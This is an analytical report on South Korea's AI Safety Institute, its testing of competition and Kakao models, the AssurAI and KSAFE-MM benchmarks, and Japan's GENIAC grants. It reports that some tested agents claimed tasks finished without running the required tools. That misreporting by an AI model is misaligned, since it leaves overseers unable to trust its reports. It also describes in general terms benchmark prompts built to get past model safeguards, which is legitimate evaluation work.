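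It is therefore unclear whether any of the 42 came from the competition. First-round models could be among them, since the teams showed their models in December 2025. K-EXAONE 2.0 could not, because LG released it in July 2026, three months after the period ended. The ministry still gave the total as 42 in August. It was probably repeating the figure from the spring, though it is also possible that the institute tested nothing new between May and early August.

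There is better evidence that the institute tested competition models at some point, whether or not they are on the list. Kim's remark about evaluating safety for the project and the ministry's account of the first-round benchmark both support this. People in the industry who suspect the institute kept quiet to avoid embarrassing domestic developers also assume that it had results for their models.

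None of this has produced a safety score that the public can match to a competition model. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 is strong in reliability and safety, but the supporting figure is its rank of ninth in the world for avoiding made-up answers. The ranking comes from Artificial Analysis and does not cover harmful output.

The testers run the models directly, have a software platform for safety evaluation, and cover cyberattacks, biological information and attempts to defeat safeguards. The accounts of the 42 tests omit how many questions the testers asked each model, how often they repeated a test, who graded the answers and what counted as a failure, so an outside researcher could not repeat the work from them.

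The Korean institute tested 42 models in 16 months, an average of one every eleven or twelve days. If its team was about as small then as it was in September 2026, it could hardly have given each model the sort of trial the British institute ran on its simulated corporate network. It probably tested most of them with question sets that software could run and grade, and examined a few more closely.

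Kim told 김 that evaluation is changing because testers can't learn what an agent will do by reading its answers to fixed questions. They have to put it in a simulated environment, give it tools and watch it finish a job. Older cyberattack tests gave a model separate security puzzles, while the newer ones check whether it can find a weakness, get into a system and reach its target. The institute is moving towards tests that take longer per model, so a future count of fewer than 42 could represent more work.

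### Publishing the results

For its first year and a half, the institute did not publish most of its results. In June 2026 it decided to publish them gradually. Kim said that from then on the institute would release as much of each evaluation as possible unless the company concerned refused, and that it might replace some models' names if a company asked.

The joint report with Singapore, published on 15 June, was the first product of the new policy. 이 called it effectively the institute's first report with detailed figures and recommendations. It found many cases in which an agent completed its task well but handled sensitive data badly, so a high competence score did not guarantee safety. Some agents also reported a task as finished without running the tools it required. The report identifies the models only as A, B and C, so a company choosing between agents can learn what problems to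 look for but not which agent to avoid.

The institute had already published results for one named model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. The ministry released the scores in December 2025, as MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reported. In a November 2026 summary of the institute's first two years, Kim mentioned no newly published scores for a named model.

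The policy's weak point is that companies can refuse to have their results published. A company whose model did badly has the most reason to refuse, so the published results will probably look better than the full set. The institute could publish results for open-weight models without consent. The ministry could also make publication a condition of entering the competition, where it already pays for the chips.

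In its August statement, the ministry argued that governments very rarely publish their tests of commercial models. Few do, but the United States is also one of them. In July 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the Korean institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai. The tests covered help with cyberattacks, biological risk and ways around the safeguards, much the same subjects as the Korean tests. 김's September article cites CAISI's work as an example of publishing results.

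### One ministry, and a host that built a model

The science ministry pays for the competition's models and oversees the institute that tests them. This dual role could matter even if the ministry never ordered anyone to change a score, because it could leave safety out of the headline results, as it did in both rounds. Outsiders can't tell whether it did so to hide an awkward result or because it thought safety was less interesting than performance.

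ETRI added a second conflict when it joined the competition in August 2025 as part of the consortium led by NC AI. It described itself as the only government-funded research institute on any of the five teams. Its researchers helped pre-train a model with 100 billion parameters, using data from the state agency NIA and GPUs from another state agency. Several ETRI sections also contributed technology from their own projects, including three that worked on language, on audio and video, and on images.

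For about five months, one part of ETRI was helping to build a competition model while another part, the Korean AISI, was helping with the benchmark that would be used to score it. In most professions, this would count as a conflict of interest even if everyone acted properly. NIA was in a similar position, since it both supplied data to ETRI's team and ran the benchmark.

The outcome gives no sign of favouritism. LG, Naver Cloud, SK Telecom and Upstage were the top four of the five teams in January 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과* (2026), so NC AI came last. This is only mildly reassuring, because safety was worth less than ten points out of 100 and a generous safety mark could not have made up for a weak model's other results. The ministry did not publish the marks that would settle the question. The conflict ended when NC AI left the competition,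 but it could return if ETRI joined a bid for the frontier project, which the ministry plans to open to consortia.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the institute close to the ministry and to ETRI. Without a legal right to early access, the institute has to rely on companies' goodwill, and the ministry has considerable influence over companies that want its chips. The ministry was able to include the institute in the first-round benchmark without a new law, whereas an independent body might have been excluded.

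The other part of the case is expertise. ETRI has some of the few people in South Korea who have trained a large model, and who therefore know where training goes wrong and which shortcuts a developer might take. It also has people who work on international standards for testing AI systems, including a specification that ETRI announced in November 2025. Kim thinks a country needs to be able to both develop and evaluate frontier models.

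The public has so far seen little of what the access produced, but the argument about access is still stronger than the one about expertise, because an institute can hire people who have trained models without sharing an employer with a competing team. Britain's institute, which is part of the government and belongs to no developer, has more than 100 technical staff.

The institute's third dependence, on the company Kakao, is growing. Under their September 2026 agreement, Kakao will supply models and agents for testing and support the infrastructure that the institute needs to test them and develop tools, as 심 reported. The two will also review the results together. Early access to Kakao's models would benefit the institute. But a tester that uses the developer's computers, discusses the findings with the developer and needs its agreement to publish them is in a weak position if the findings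 are bad.

Lee Jeong-heon wants to amend the AI Basic Act, South Korea's main law on AI, to make the institute legally independent and give it its own budget and control over hiring. He argues that being part of ETRI makes it harder for the institute to recruit specialists and evaluate models independently. Legal independence would remove the conflict with ETRI. Whether it would do much to reduce the ministry's influence depends on who would set the new budget and appoint the director, which 김's account of the proposal does not cover. A firm rule that the institute must publish its results for state-funded models would probably help more, and sooner, because outsiders could then check the work.

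### Testing other countries' models

Kim hopes the institute will one day test foreign AI systems for other governments. *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026) reported on 23 September that Kim wants South Korea to volunteer if the United States and China ever need a third country to evaluate their AI.

The idea responds to a gap in any agreement between those two governments. Washington had by then proposed that each side tell the other about serious AI incidents. Even if they set up such a system, neither is likely to let the other inspect its most important models, so somebody else would have to check how dangerous a model was. Kim thinks AI could eventually come under an international control regime like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and he wants South Korea to have a say in the rules. In August he told the British side, which coordinates the network, that South Korea would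 take an active part if the national institutes did these evaluations together.

He called it a hope and a premature scenario, and said that South Korea would first need frontier AI technology and the skill to evaluate it.

The need for frontier technology complicates the proposal. If South Korea builds a model that rivals the best, its institute will understand such models better, but its government will also own part of a competitor to the companies whose models the institute would judge. China also has reason to doubt the proposal because South Korea is an American ally, and in 2026 its ministry or its institute signed cooperation agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Beijing might prefer a country with fewer ties to American developers, or an international body.

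Evaluators also need a reputation, and they get one by publishing work that others can check. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the Korean company Think for BL, told 김 he thinks South Korea would carry more weight if it tried out international standards in its own industries and public services and reported what worked. He expects AI standards to need trial and correction, just as doctors needed a great deal of clinical experience to settle on the blood pressure at which to start treatment. Park's company trains specialists in AI reliability, so he would benefit from more of this work, but his argument is a good one.

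The institute could start with Chinese open-weight models, which Korean developers already build on more than any others. The American and Japanese institutes have both tested models from Z.ai, so a published Korean evaluation of the same models would let readers compare the three institutes' results. It would also be useful in Korea even if the American and Chinese governments never asked for it.

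### Whether the institute is big enough

By October, the main argument that South Korea was not ready was the comparison with Britain. Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, had said Britain was well suited to lead on international AI safety standards. Shortly afterwards, 김 wrote that South Korea lagged well behind in specialist staff, computing and organisation. British testers receive new models from the large developers before release, and were then examining Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

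The figures below come from Lee's office, except for the British staff numbers, which the British institute published. The budgets are in billions of won.

| Country | Staff in September 2026 | Planned staff | 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | Not given | 8.9 |
| United States | 34 | 80 | About 23.2 |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, about 200 in the long run | More than 80, after a supplementary budget |
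| United Kingdom | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | Not given | About 121.6 |

The South Korean staff figure covers only the people who test models, whereas the American and Japanese figures cover "related" staff, which may include policy and administration. The comparison with Britain is fairer because the British figure separates out technical staff. It also shows the largest gap, with more than 100 technical staff in Britain and six in South Korea. The British budget is about 14 times the South Korean one.

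The institute has five GPU servers, two of them rented from a commercial cloud company. If each holds eight GPUs, a common arrangement, the institute has 40 GPUs. A single team in the competition is due to get about 1,000. Lee's office said the institute's equipment was too limited to properly test models with trillions of parameters, or models that run without safeguards.

The GPU shortage mainly limits the institute's testing of open-weight models, which it can test without anyone's permission but has to run on its own machines. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the institute can test it without many GPUs of its own. The competition's second-round entries have 250 to 750 billion parameters, fewer than a trillion, but running one repeatedly through a long simulated attack would still tie up a large part of the equipment.

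Kim named access as the main remaining problem, and remarked that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate them. More money, even enough to hire 100 testers, would not by itself change that. A larger team could help, though, because a developer has little reason to hand over an unreleased model to testers who lack the time or equipment to find anything the developer's own staff missed.

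The institute is also taking on work beyond testing. On 12 November 2026, it and the ministry launched a group of 80 members of the public who report errors and dangerous behaviour in AI services. The institute is to verify the reports, use them in its research and pass them on to the companies. As early as the beginning of 2027, it also plans to open a website where anyone can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the right agency. User reports could help testers decide what to look for.

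Kim would like the institute to share evaluations with companies that specialise in each field, and to help those companies reach an international level. Testing whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different knowledge from testing whether it is addictive for teenagers. He also wants other countries to recognise Korean results, so that a company would not have to repeat similar tests in each market. For that to work, the institute would have to check the private testers, because they would depend on the developers for business.

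The sealed test facility that Kim has asked the government for would help with some of this. The institute would equip it with machines for running models and with its own test tools. The isolation would stop an agent that misbehaved during a test from damaging other systems. The facility would also let the institute test a company's model without relying on that company's computers. In November 2026 it was still only a request.

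## The published safety test of Kakao's Kanana model

Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 scored higher on various safety benchmarks than two foreign models, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Mistral 0.3 from the French company Mistral AI. The science ministry announced the results on 29 December 2025. Kanana Essence 1.5 was the only named model whose results the Korean AISI had published by August 2026.

Kim (2026), in *Kakao’s Lightweight Language Model ‘Kanana-2’ Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment*, says the ministry, the institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards body, ran the test. Kim also calls it South Korea's first AI safety evaluation. That is too broad, since the institute's list of 42 tested models goes back to January 2025. The ministry claimed only that it was the first for a domestic model. According to MLex, the ministry wanted the test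 to build up the country's ability to test advanced systems with its own tools and so contribute to international testing.

MLex and Kim report that Kanana scored higher but do not give the scores, the number of questions or the kinds of harm tested. 이 mentions the test but not its outcome. The ministry's full statement in Korean may give the missing details. The size of the lead matters because a gap of one or two points on a safety benchmark can come from the choice of questions or grader.

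It is also unclear what kind of model was tested. MLex calls Kanana Essence 1.5 multimodal, meaning it handles images or sound as well as text. 심 mentions a joint test that same year of a language model called Kanana-1.5-9.8B. These are probably the same model, with 9.8 billion parameters. If so, the smallest model in the competition's second round was about 25 times as large.

### AssurAI, the likely benchmark

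The ministry said it had used its own evaluation tools. One of them was probably AssurAI, a Korean-language safety benchmark that appeared in November 2025, a month before the announcement. Kakao, TTA and the university KAIST developed the benchmark under a ministry project, with help from two other universities and the data company Selectstar.

None of the three accounts of the December test mentions AssurAI, so the evidence that the test used it is circumstantial. TTA was involved in both the test and AssurAI, and the AssurAI team had already tried its questions on Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model, which belong to the same two families the ministry chose. But the Korean AISI also builds datasets, and the ministry referred to several benchmarks, so AssurAI may have been one of several used.

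*AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 11,480 prompts, of which 9,560 test text and the rest test images, video and audio. The prompts cover 35 risks, 30 adapted from an existing list called AIR 2024 and five from work at MIT. They include familiar risks, such as weapons, child abuse and fraud, and slower social harms, such as people relying on AI until they lose the habit of thinking for themselves. Discrimination has 1,000 prompts and privacy has 900, so a simple average over all prompts would give those two subjects extra weight.

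Specialists wrote the first tenth of the material by hand, and paid crowd workers produced the rest based on those examples. Three people labelled each item independently, and other experts then checked for errors and bias. About a third of the prompts are direct risky questions. The rest are less direct, for example giving the model a character to play or steering a long conversation towards a dangerous subject.

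Lim and colleagues tested compressed versions of four open-weight models, using OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini to rate each text reply from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe). LG's EXAONE 3.5 averaged 3.90, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3.87, Mistral 3.79, and Llama 3.1 averaged 3.30. The differences among the top three were not statistically significant, but all three scored clearly higher than Llama. That gap may be more important than the paper suggests. The paper reports that the choice of model explains about 5.5 percent of the variation, but its own test statistic implies about a third.

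So the ministry's two comparison models came from the families that had finished third and last in this trial. Both are well-known models of about the right size, so this doesn't prove that the ministry chose them because they were weak. But if the December test did rely on AssurAI, Llama 3.1 was easy to beat, and Qwen would have been harder.

Llama's low score may also partly reflect how the answers were graded. Lim and colleagues think Llama tended to reason about the context of a request rather than refuse it outright. That can be a failure, and Llama did score lower on violent and sexual content, but a careful answer to a sensitive question is sometimes better than a refusal. If the grading favors refusals, such an answer will get a lower score, and a developer could improve its score by making its model refuse more often.

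I would expect the choice of grader to matter even more for a Korean benchmark.

 

AssurAI exists because tests written in English miss Korean customs and sensitivities, but a small American model grades the replies. If that model fails to detect an insult that any Korean would recognise, it will rate the reply as safe. Lim and colleagues calibrated the text scores against averaged human ratings, which helps, but they did not do this for images and video.

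An overall average can also hide a weakness. Google's video generator Veo 2.0 averaged 4.06 on plain questions and 1.88 on prompts that called for step-by-step reasoning. The second figure is only a rough indication, because it comes from just 17 videos and the team graded a single frame from each. Still, a ranking of Kanana, Llama and Mistral by total score could hide a similar difference.

### Kakao's part in building the test

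Kakao helped develop the AssurAI dataset by running its questions on Kakao's commercial models and giving the results to the dataset's designers, who then revised it. Three Kakao employees are among the paper's co-authors. ZDNet Korea reported that in October 2026 Kakao described AssurAI to developers as one of its own datasets.

If the ministry used AssurAI in December, Kakao had helped write the test its own model took. Its engineers knew what kinds of question to expect and how the grading worked. They could also have influenced which questions were kept, for example by arguing that a prompt their model failed was ambiguous. Kakao's involvement might equally have made the test harder for Kanana, since a team looking for useful questions would want to keep the ones that a real commercial model failed. There is no evidence that Kakao trained Kanana on the questions.

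Kakao's involvement also had a benefit. The company runs services that millions of Koreans use, so it knows more than a university laboratory about what people ask and where a model goes wrong. Excluding developers entirely from benchmark design would make the tests less realistic.

A better remedy would be for the institute to write a second, secret set of questions on the same 35 risks and publish a model's scores on both sets. If Kanana led on the public questions but not on the secret ones, familiarity with the test would be the obvious explanation. The secret set would also help in testing other developers' models, because the AssurAI questions are public and anyone can now train a model on them.

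### What the result supports

The December result shows only that Kanana did better on the chosen benchmarks than two models of similar size, Mistral 0.3 and Llama 3.1. Those models came out in May and July 2024, so they were about a year and a half old. A company choosing a small model at the end of 2025 had newer options, and would have learned little about them from this test.

Scoring better than the other two models also doesn't show that Kanana is safe, because all three could have given harmful answers often, with Kanana doing so slightly less. A reader would need the failure rates, preferably by type of harm, to decide whether Kanana was suitable for a children's service or a bank.

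The test came too late to affect the release. The institute had not yet tested any model before its release, so people could already use Kanana when the ministry announced the result. If Kanana had done badly, Kakao could have corrected a later version or withdrawn the model, but only after people had started using it.

The result also does not cover the models that the ministry funds through the competition, because Kakao applied in 2025 and lost. The closest thing to a published Korean safety score for one of the competing companies is the 3.90 that LG's EXAONE 3.5 received in the AssurAI trial. But that model is much older than LG's entries, and the benchmark's developers ran the trial to check the benchmark itself.

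It is also unclear whether the test covered the dangers that Korea AISI says need attention at the national level, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. AssurAI has a category for weapons, but its prompts check whether a model will produce content that encourages making or smuggling them, not how much a determined person could achieve with the model's help. A test of harmful answers was probably a sensible place to start for a model of roughly ten billion parameters, but the competition's much larger models need further testing.

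The test showed that the ministry, the institute and TTA could evaluate a commercial model and publish the result with the developer's name. A mixed result would have been a more convincing first publication. The only named result favors a Korean company, and outsiders cannot know whether the unpublished results for other Korean models are as good.

### How rare such publication is

In August 2026 the ministry claimed that governments very rarely publish such tests, citing a count it gave to Money Today. By that count, Britain had published them only in two joint projects with the United States, and Japan, Singapore, the European Union, Canada, France and Australia had never published any.

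The count for Britain looks too low. The same article mentions the British institute's published network-attack test of an OpenAI model, and the institute also published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The statement about Japan is now out of date because J-AISI has since evaluated GLM-5.3, although the model South Korea tested was a domestic one.

The ministry is right that publication is uncommon, but what a published test reports matters more than how many tests are published. The British result for the OpenAI model, two completed attacks in ten attempts, is meaningful without a comparison to another model, and researchers can run a later model through the same network to see whether it does better. A result such as "safer than Llama 3.1" becomes less informative every time a developer releases a better model, unless readers also have the scores and the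 questions.

### Tests by the companies themselves

Kakao published more detail about its next models than press accounts give about the state test. In August 2026 it released safety scores for two small versions of Kanana-2, with 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters. Both scored 0.70 on AssurAI. The larger model scored higher than Gemma (0.66) and Qwen (0.62), and both margins were wider than the smaller model's lead over the Gemma model it was compared with.

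The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* explains that Kakao regrouped the 35 risks into five groups: social risks, sexual content and child protection, crime, violence, and violations of rights. Kim reports that the smaller model did well on crime, while the larger one beat its rivals on sexual content and child protection and on violations of rights. Neither article gives the scores for each group. They also don't explain how Kakao turned the judge's ratings into a score out of one, so 0.70 can't be soundly compared with the 3.90 that EXAONE 3.5 received in the earlier trial.

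Kakao put both models online on 28 July, three weeks before it published the scores. It now plans to test each of its own models before public release. Its September agreement with the Korean AISI covers language models first, then multimodal models and agents, after which Kakao and the institute will build a test tool together. Kakao presents the agreement as a way to make its results more credible.

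At Kakao, a safety team reviews planned services and a separate risk-management body approves their launch. Kakao acknowledges that not every service can go through this process, and it gives the other teams written guidelines instead. As of October 2026, it was also planning checks that would detect at each step whether an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

Naver has also widened its process. In July 2026 it published a second version of its safety framework, which sorts the risks of AI services into 110 items and covers a service from planning to operation, according to Newsway. Such a framework shows what a company intends to check, but outsiders still need test results to know how its models perform.

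The telecoms company KT has concentrated on building benchmarks. It helped develop XL-SafetyBench, the ten-country test to which people from the Korean AISI also contributed (서, 2026, *KT, AI 안전성·문화적 민감성 평가 벤치마크 'XL-SafetyBench' 공개*). Later in June 2026 it released KSAFE-MM, which it developed with Korea University for models that handle both images and text.

KSAFE-MM has 14,135 test samples in two parts. One part adapts risks that exist everywhere to a Korean setting, and the other covers Korean subjects such as rental fraud and the dispute with Japan over the Dokdo islets. KT ran the benchmark on 12 models, including Google's Gemma and Naver's HyperCLOVA X, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*. The newspaper does not report the models' scores.

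KT's software automates most of the test writing. It gathers sensitive topics from local online communities, turns them into questions, creates matching images and then writes versions meant to get past a model's safeguards. This takes much less human work than AssurAI's method, which uses expert drafting and three human labels per item, and makes outdated questions easier to replace. KT claims that other countries could use the software to build their own benchmarks even without cultural experts, and the team tried it in Japanese.

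That claim needs more evidence than one trial. Online communities are useful for finding disputes, but they don't reliably show what most people think, and someone still has to decide which answers count as safe. For example, an answer about Dokdo that seems neutral in Tokyo may cause offence in Seoul. Software can write the question in Korean and Japanese, but people who know each country should still check the grading.

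## Japan's GENIAC programme and the government's trial of domestic models

Japan's economy ministry uses GENIAC to support many domestic developers at once, without narrowing them down to a single winner. The programme pays half or two thirds of the eligible cost of building a model, most of which is computing. Funding usually lasts about six months, after which developers can apply again. Turing (2026), a self-driving car developer, announced its fourth selection in May 2026.

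GENIAC began in February 2024 as part of a research programme on post-5G networks that the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a state funding agency, has managed since 2020. METI fitted generative AI into this programme by describing it, in *「競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」次回公募に関する検討状況について*, as a "killer application" of the post-5G era. METI writes the research plan, provides the money and does the first screening of applicants. NEDO runs the call for applications, does the second screening, pays the grants and checks the results.

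Slides by METI's 杉之尾 divide the programme into computing, data and knowledge. The knowledge part includes matching events with possible customers. About 120 people attended one of these events, according to GENIAC.

The government's supplementary budget for fiscal 2023 included 29 billion yen to speed up AI development. The money paid for computing subsidies and for trials in which companies shared data with AI developers. The same budget set aside another 156.6 billion yen to build AI computing capacity in Japan.

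### What the grant pays for

The fourth and latest cycle opened on 27 January 2026 with NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026). NEDO pays half of a large company's eligible costs and two thirds of a smaller one's. It set no limit on a single grant but had only about 10 billion yen (a little over $60 million) for the whole call. It chose 16 projects, so if it spent the whole budget, the average grant would be about 625 million yen ($4 million). In the Korean competition, the GPUs planned for each team for the second half of 2026 cost about $30 million.

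Large companies can claim only for computing and for outside help with preparing data. Smaller ones can also claim for supplies, other contractors and some travel to test a model with a customer abroad. In the third cycle, smaller companies could claim only for the same costs as large ones, according to NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に係る公募要領* (2025).

Applicants must arrange their own computing. METI's *計算リソースについて* requires them to negotiate with a provider before they apply and to report the type, price and period of use. They can't buy it from a university or a public research institute. Applicants that will pay in dollars must also state their assumed exchange rate on the application form, so METI evidently expects some of the money to go to foreign cloud companies. This dependence is limited because developers keep their models after the rental ends, but Japan's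 domestic models still partly rely on foreign suppliers during development.

The subsidy covers computing for three purposes: development, which every project must include; building the tools and interfaces that outside users need; and running the model for those users during a trial. The developer may not charge these users while the grant lasts.

METI also lets developers train a model from scratch, continue the pre-training of an existing model from any country, or fine-tune a Japanese one, which means adjusting a finished model with a smaller set of examples. Asilla, a company that analyses security-camera footage, took the second route and is building two models, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, on Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a NEDO project sheet. METI is funding this work, whereas Naver lost its place in the Korean competition over borrowed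 encoders.

The Japanese rule makes sense if the aim is to produce useful things quickly. Asilla has 8 million video records of unusual events and plans to turn them into about 1.5 million question-and-answer pairs. Few other developers have that material, and training a general model from scratch would use up most of a small grant before Asilla could apply its data. However, companies that always start from Qwen may learn little about how to build a replacement for it. METI partly allows for this by offering up to a year, twice the normal period, to developers that train from scratch and test the model with users.

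### How METI and NEDO choose

Applicants need a research and development base in Japan. In the third cycle, NEDO also accepted Japanese subsidiaries of foreign companies, provided they committed to developing models in Japan over the long term.

METI's Commerce and Information Policy Bureau does the first screening. NEDO then does a second one with outside experts from universities, research institutes and companies, and its own contract committee makes the final decision. The two bodies judge three things in the fourth cycle:

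- The proposed technology. They look for novelty, a demanding numerical target and a realistic schedule. The project must fit the programme's purpose and must not infringe anyone's rights in data or existing models.
- The applicant's ability. They ask whether the staff have trained large models before, what the company achieved with any earlier GENIAC grant and what users think of its models.
- The route to practical use. They consider the market, the plan for introducing the model and how much of its know-how the developer will publish. A trial with a user company earns extra points, and a trial with one abroad earns more.

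NEDO also gives extra points to companies that hold certain official certificates for supporting women, parents or young workers, and to those that promise to raise wages. The published criteria for the third and fourth cycles do not include safety testing, so applicants get no specific credit for promising to have their models tested for harmful answers.

NEDO selects the winners in private and does not answer questions about the selection. It publishes the winners, a summary of their projects and the names of the outside experts, and it tells unsuccessful applicants why it rejected them. The Korean ministry published more about its second round, but only after complaints. GENIAC has attracted less attention because a rejected company loses one grant and can apply again, whereas Motif lost its place in a national contest.

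### The four cycles

The dates below come from METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026), except the fourth cycle's, which are the dates METI expected when it opened the call.

| Cycle | Development period | Some of the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February to August 2024 | Turing |
| 2 | October 2024 to April 2025 | Turing, ABEJA, AIdeaLab |
| 3 | August 2025 to March 2026 | Turing, ABEJA, AIdeaLab, Direava, Kotoba Technologies |
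| 4 | July 2026 to January 2027 | Asilla, Elith |

The third cycle had up to 10 billion yen, about the same as the fourth. The 29 billion yen from the 2023 supplementary budget is not directly comparable, because it also covered work on data.

The early projects differed greatly in ambition. NEDO's *ポスト5G情報通信システムの開発* lists projects to build a multimodal model with 100 billion parameters, another with a trillion, and an open model about as capable as GPT-3 that would be good at Japanese. Others were for anime, medicines, speech, food retail and fully self-driving cars. By the second cycle, the programme had turned towards images, sound and particular industries.

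The third cycle went further in that direction. NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システムの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧* includes Direava's model for assisting surgeons, Degas's for interpreting satellite and aerial data, and Airion's for writing factory controller programs. Kotoba Technologies was improving a real-time speech model, and NexaScience was developing agents that would carry out research and development on their own.

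NEDO claimed in its rules for a later prize contest that the first cycle produced models with very high performance, on a par with the best in the world. It referred readers to METI's performance evaluation of each recipient. As the funder, NEDO has an obvious reason to describe its own grants favourably. "On a par with the best" can also mean many things when the models do different jobs.

### ABEJA's two grants

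One recipient of the funding, ABEJA, sells an AI platform to businesses. In the second cycle it set out to make two language models, one with up to 50 billion parameters and the other with up to 10 billion. According to NEDO's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システムの開発*, the larger model was to match the best in the world on selected business tasks, and the smaller one was to perform well enough for everyday use at a reasonable cost.

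ABEJA planned to continue pre-training both models and build a dataset of instructions for the chosen tasks. It would then train the models to follow those instructions, first for the tasks and then for particular fields of business. Finally, it would put the models on its platform and sell them.

The company promised to publish an account of its work, some of the training code and some models, but not the models that had been through the later stages of training. Those stages largely determine how a model answers a dangerous request, so an outside test of the published version could give a different result from a test of the version customers use.

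For the third cycle, ABEJA proposed to take a language model with at most a few tens of billions of parameters and train it to handle long documents, plan its work and use software tools. ABEJA would then build agents on the model. According to NEDO's sheet for the second grant, a company would supply data and try the agents on work its business depends on, with everything running on the customer's own computers. ABEJA would not publish the model trained on that company's data.

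An agent of this kind needs more testing than a chatbot because it acts on real files and systems. But J-AISI could not download ABEJA's customised model the way it downloaded GLM-5.3. It would need permission from ABEJA and probably from the customer.

Neither sheet lists safety testing among ABEJA's planned steps. Asilla also plans to measure only performance, meaning how well the models identify and understand unusual events and how well they perform at a real site. A company might test for safety without mentioning it in a short public summary, and its business customers may insist on such tests. Still, the summaries reflect what METI and NEDO asked applicants to describe.

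### Many small bets

South Korea's contest and GENIAC can both produce good models, but a single failure does less damage in GENIAC. If one of 16 GENIAC projects goes wrong, METI loses a small share of the budget, and nobody has to explain why the country's chosen champion did badly. METI also doesn't have to compare a surgical model with a video generator on a single scale, and no formula in GENIAC has as much influence as the one that separated LG from Motif in South Korea's contest.

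METI can stop a project or change its content if progress or conditions require it, but it aims for most projects to succeed. Its *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業 研究開発計画* (2026) sets two goals for the whole post-5G programme: at least 80 percent of projects should meet their targets, and at least half of the technology should be in practical use about three years after the projects end.

The average grant of $4 million, even with a company's own contribution, is too small to produce a model that rivals the best American ones. METI could give one applicant much more, since a single grant has no upper limit, but this would leave less for the others. The six-month period also favours work that a company can finish quickly, such as adapting a model someone else has trained.

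The variety of projects also affects safety testing. The Korean AISI could concentrate on a handful of competition models that are all general-purpose and can be tested with the same questions. In Japan, a tester would need to know about surgery, factory equipment and security cameras. Standard questions about bombs and fraud would reveal almost nothing about Airion's model, which could do harm by writing a faulty program for a machine. For Asilla's models, it would be more useful to test whether they wrongly flag some kinds of people as suspicious.

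At the Korean AISI's average pace, testing 16 models would take about six months, as long as a GENIAC cycle. It would make more sense to give each model a basic check and save the longer tests for the riskier projects. Size alone would be a poor way to choose them, because a fairly small model trained on pharmaceutical research could need to be tested with questions about dangerous chemicals, while a much larger model for making cartoons would not.

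### Is safety testing a condition of the money?

The published rules for the third and fourth cycles do not make it a condition of selection. METI's bureau and NEDO's committees choose the recipients, and J-AISI has no role in the procedure, although METI backs both the programme and the institute.

The later checks don't require safety targets either. METI exempts GENIAC's model projects from interim targets because the projects are so short. NEDO assesses whether each project has met the targets that METI and outside experts agreed for it. The targets that applicants must propose are measures of performance, such as benchmark scores. The general rules let each project decide whether to include a safety target, and a project that makes a safety product presumably would.

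After the grant ends, recipients in the third cycle must report each year for five years on how they are commercialising the work. If they profit from it, NEDO may ask them to repay some or all of the grant. NEDO collects these reports to follow the commercial results, but they would also be a convenient place to record safety tests and serious incidents, because customers would be using the models by then.

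METI has some reasons for leaving safety out. Applicants can't submit safety results for a model they haven't built yet. Many recipients are small companies that already pay a third of the cost, and a long compulsory test might take up much of a six-month project. A single test would also suit some of these models badly. The ministry already publishes guidance elsewhere, including the AI guidelines for businesses that it issued with the communications ministry in April 2024.

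These are good arguments against a uniform exam for every applicant, but weaker ones against asking for a safety testing plan. Applicants who want the extra points must already explain to NEDO how they will test a model's usefulness with customers. In the same part of the form, NEDO could ask which harms they expect and how they will test for them. J-AISI's evaluation tool is free, so a company with a language model could at least start with that. The grant already covers computing for a developer's trials of its own model, and METI could make clear that this includes safety tests.

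NEDO also imposes strict conditions when it cares about a risk, such as technology leaks. Every applicant in the fourth cycle had to submit a form on how it would prevent its most important technology from leaking. The applicant must limit which employees have access, pay them well enough that they are less likely to leave, and have those who do leave promise confidentiality. Partners that hold the technology must accept similar rules. If a recipient refuses to correct a weakness, NEDO can take steps equivalent to cancelling the grant.

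This requirement has some value for safety, since someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. However, NEDO aims to protect an economic asset, and the form doesn't cover what a model does once its owner releases it. The requirement does show that a safety condition with consequences would fit into the existing procedure, even for small companies.

The user trials make the omission more important. METI's *「ＧＥＮＩＡＣ」の今後の公募に関する検討状況について* (2025) defines such a trial as putting a model to work in a company, or offering it to individuals, and collecting data and opinions on how much it helped, such as hours saved, accuracy and user satisfaction. METI therefore rewards developers for getting a new model to real users within months, and none of these measures would detect harmful answers. Users may report problems they notice, but they are unlikely to try to defeat the safeguards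 as a tester would.

METI also now gives less weight to openness. In the third cycle, developers got credit for publishing the model, the code and details of the training data, although none of this was compulsory. On openness, the fourth-cycle criteria cover only how much know-how a developer will share, for example on a technical blog or in a talk, and what it will publish about its user trial. NEDO states that recipients don't have to publish the model, the code or the data.

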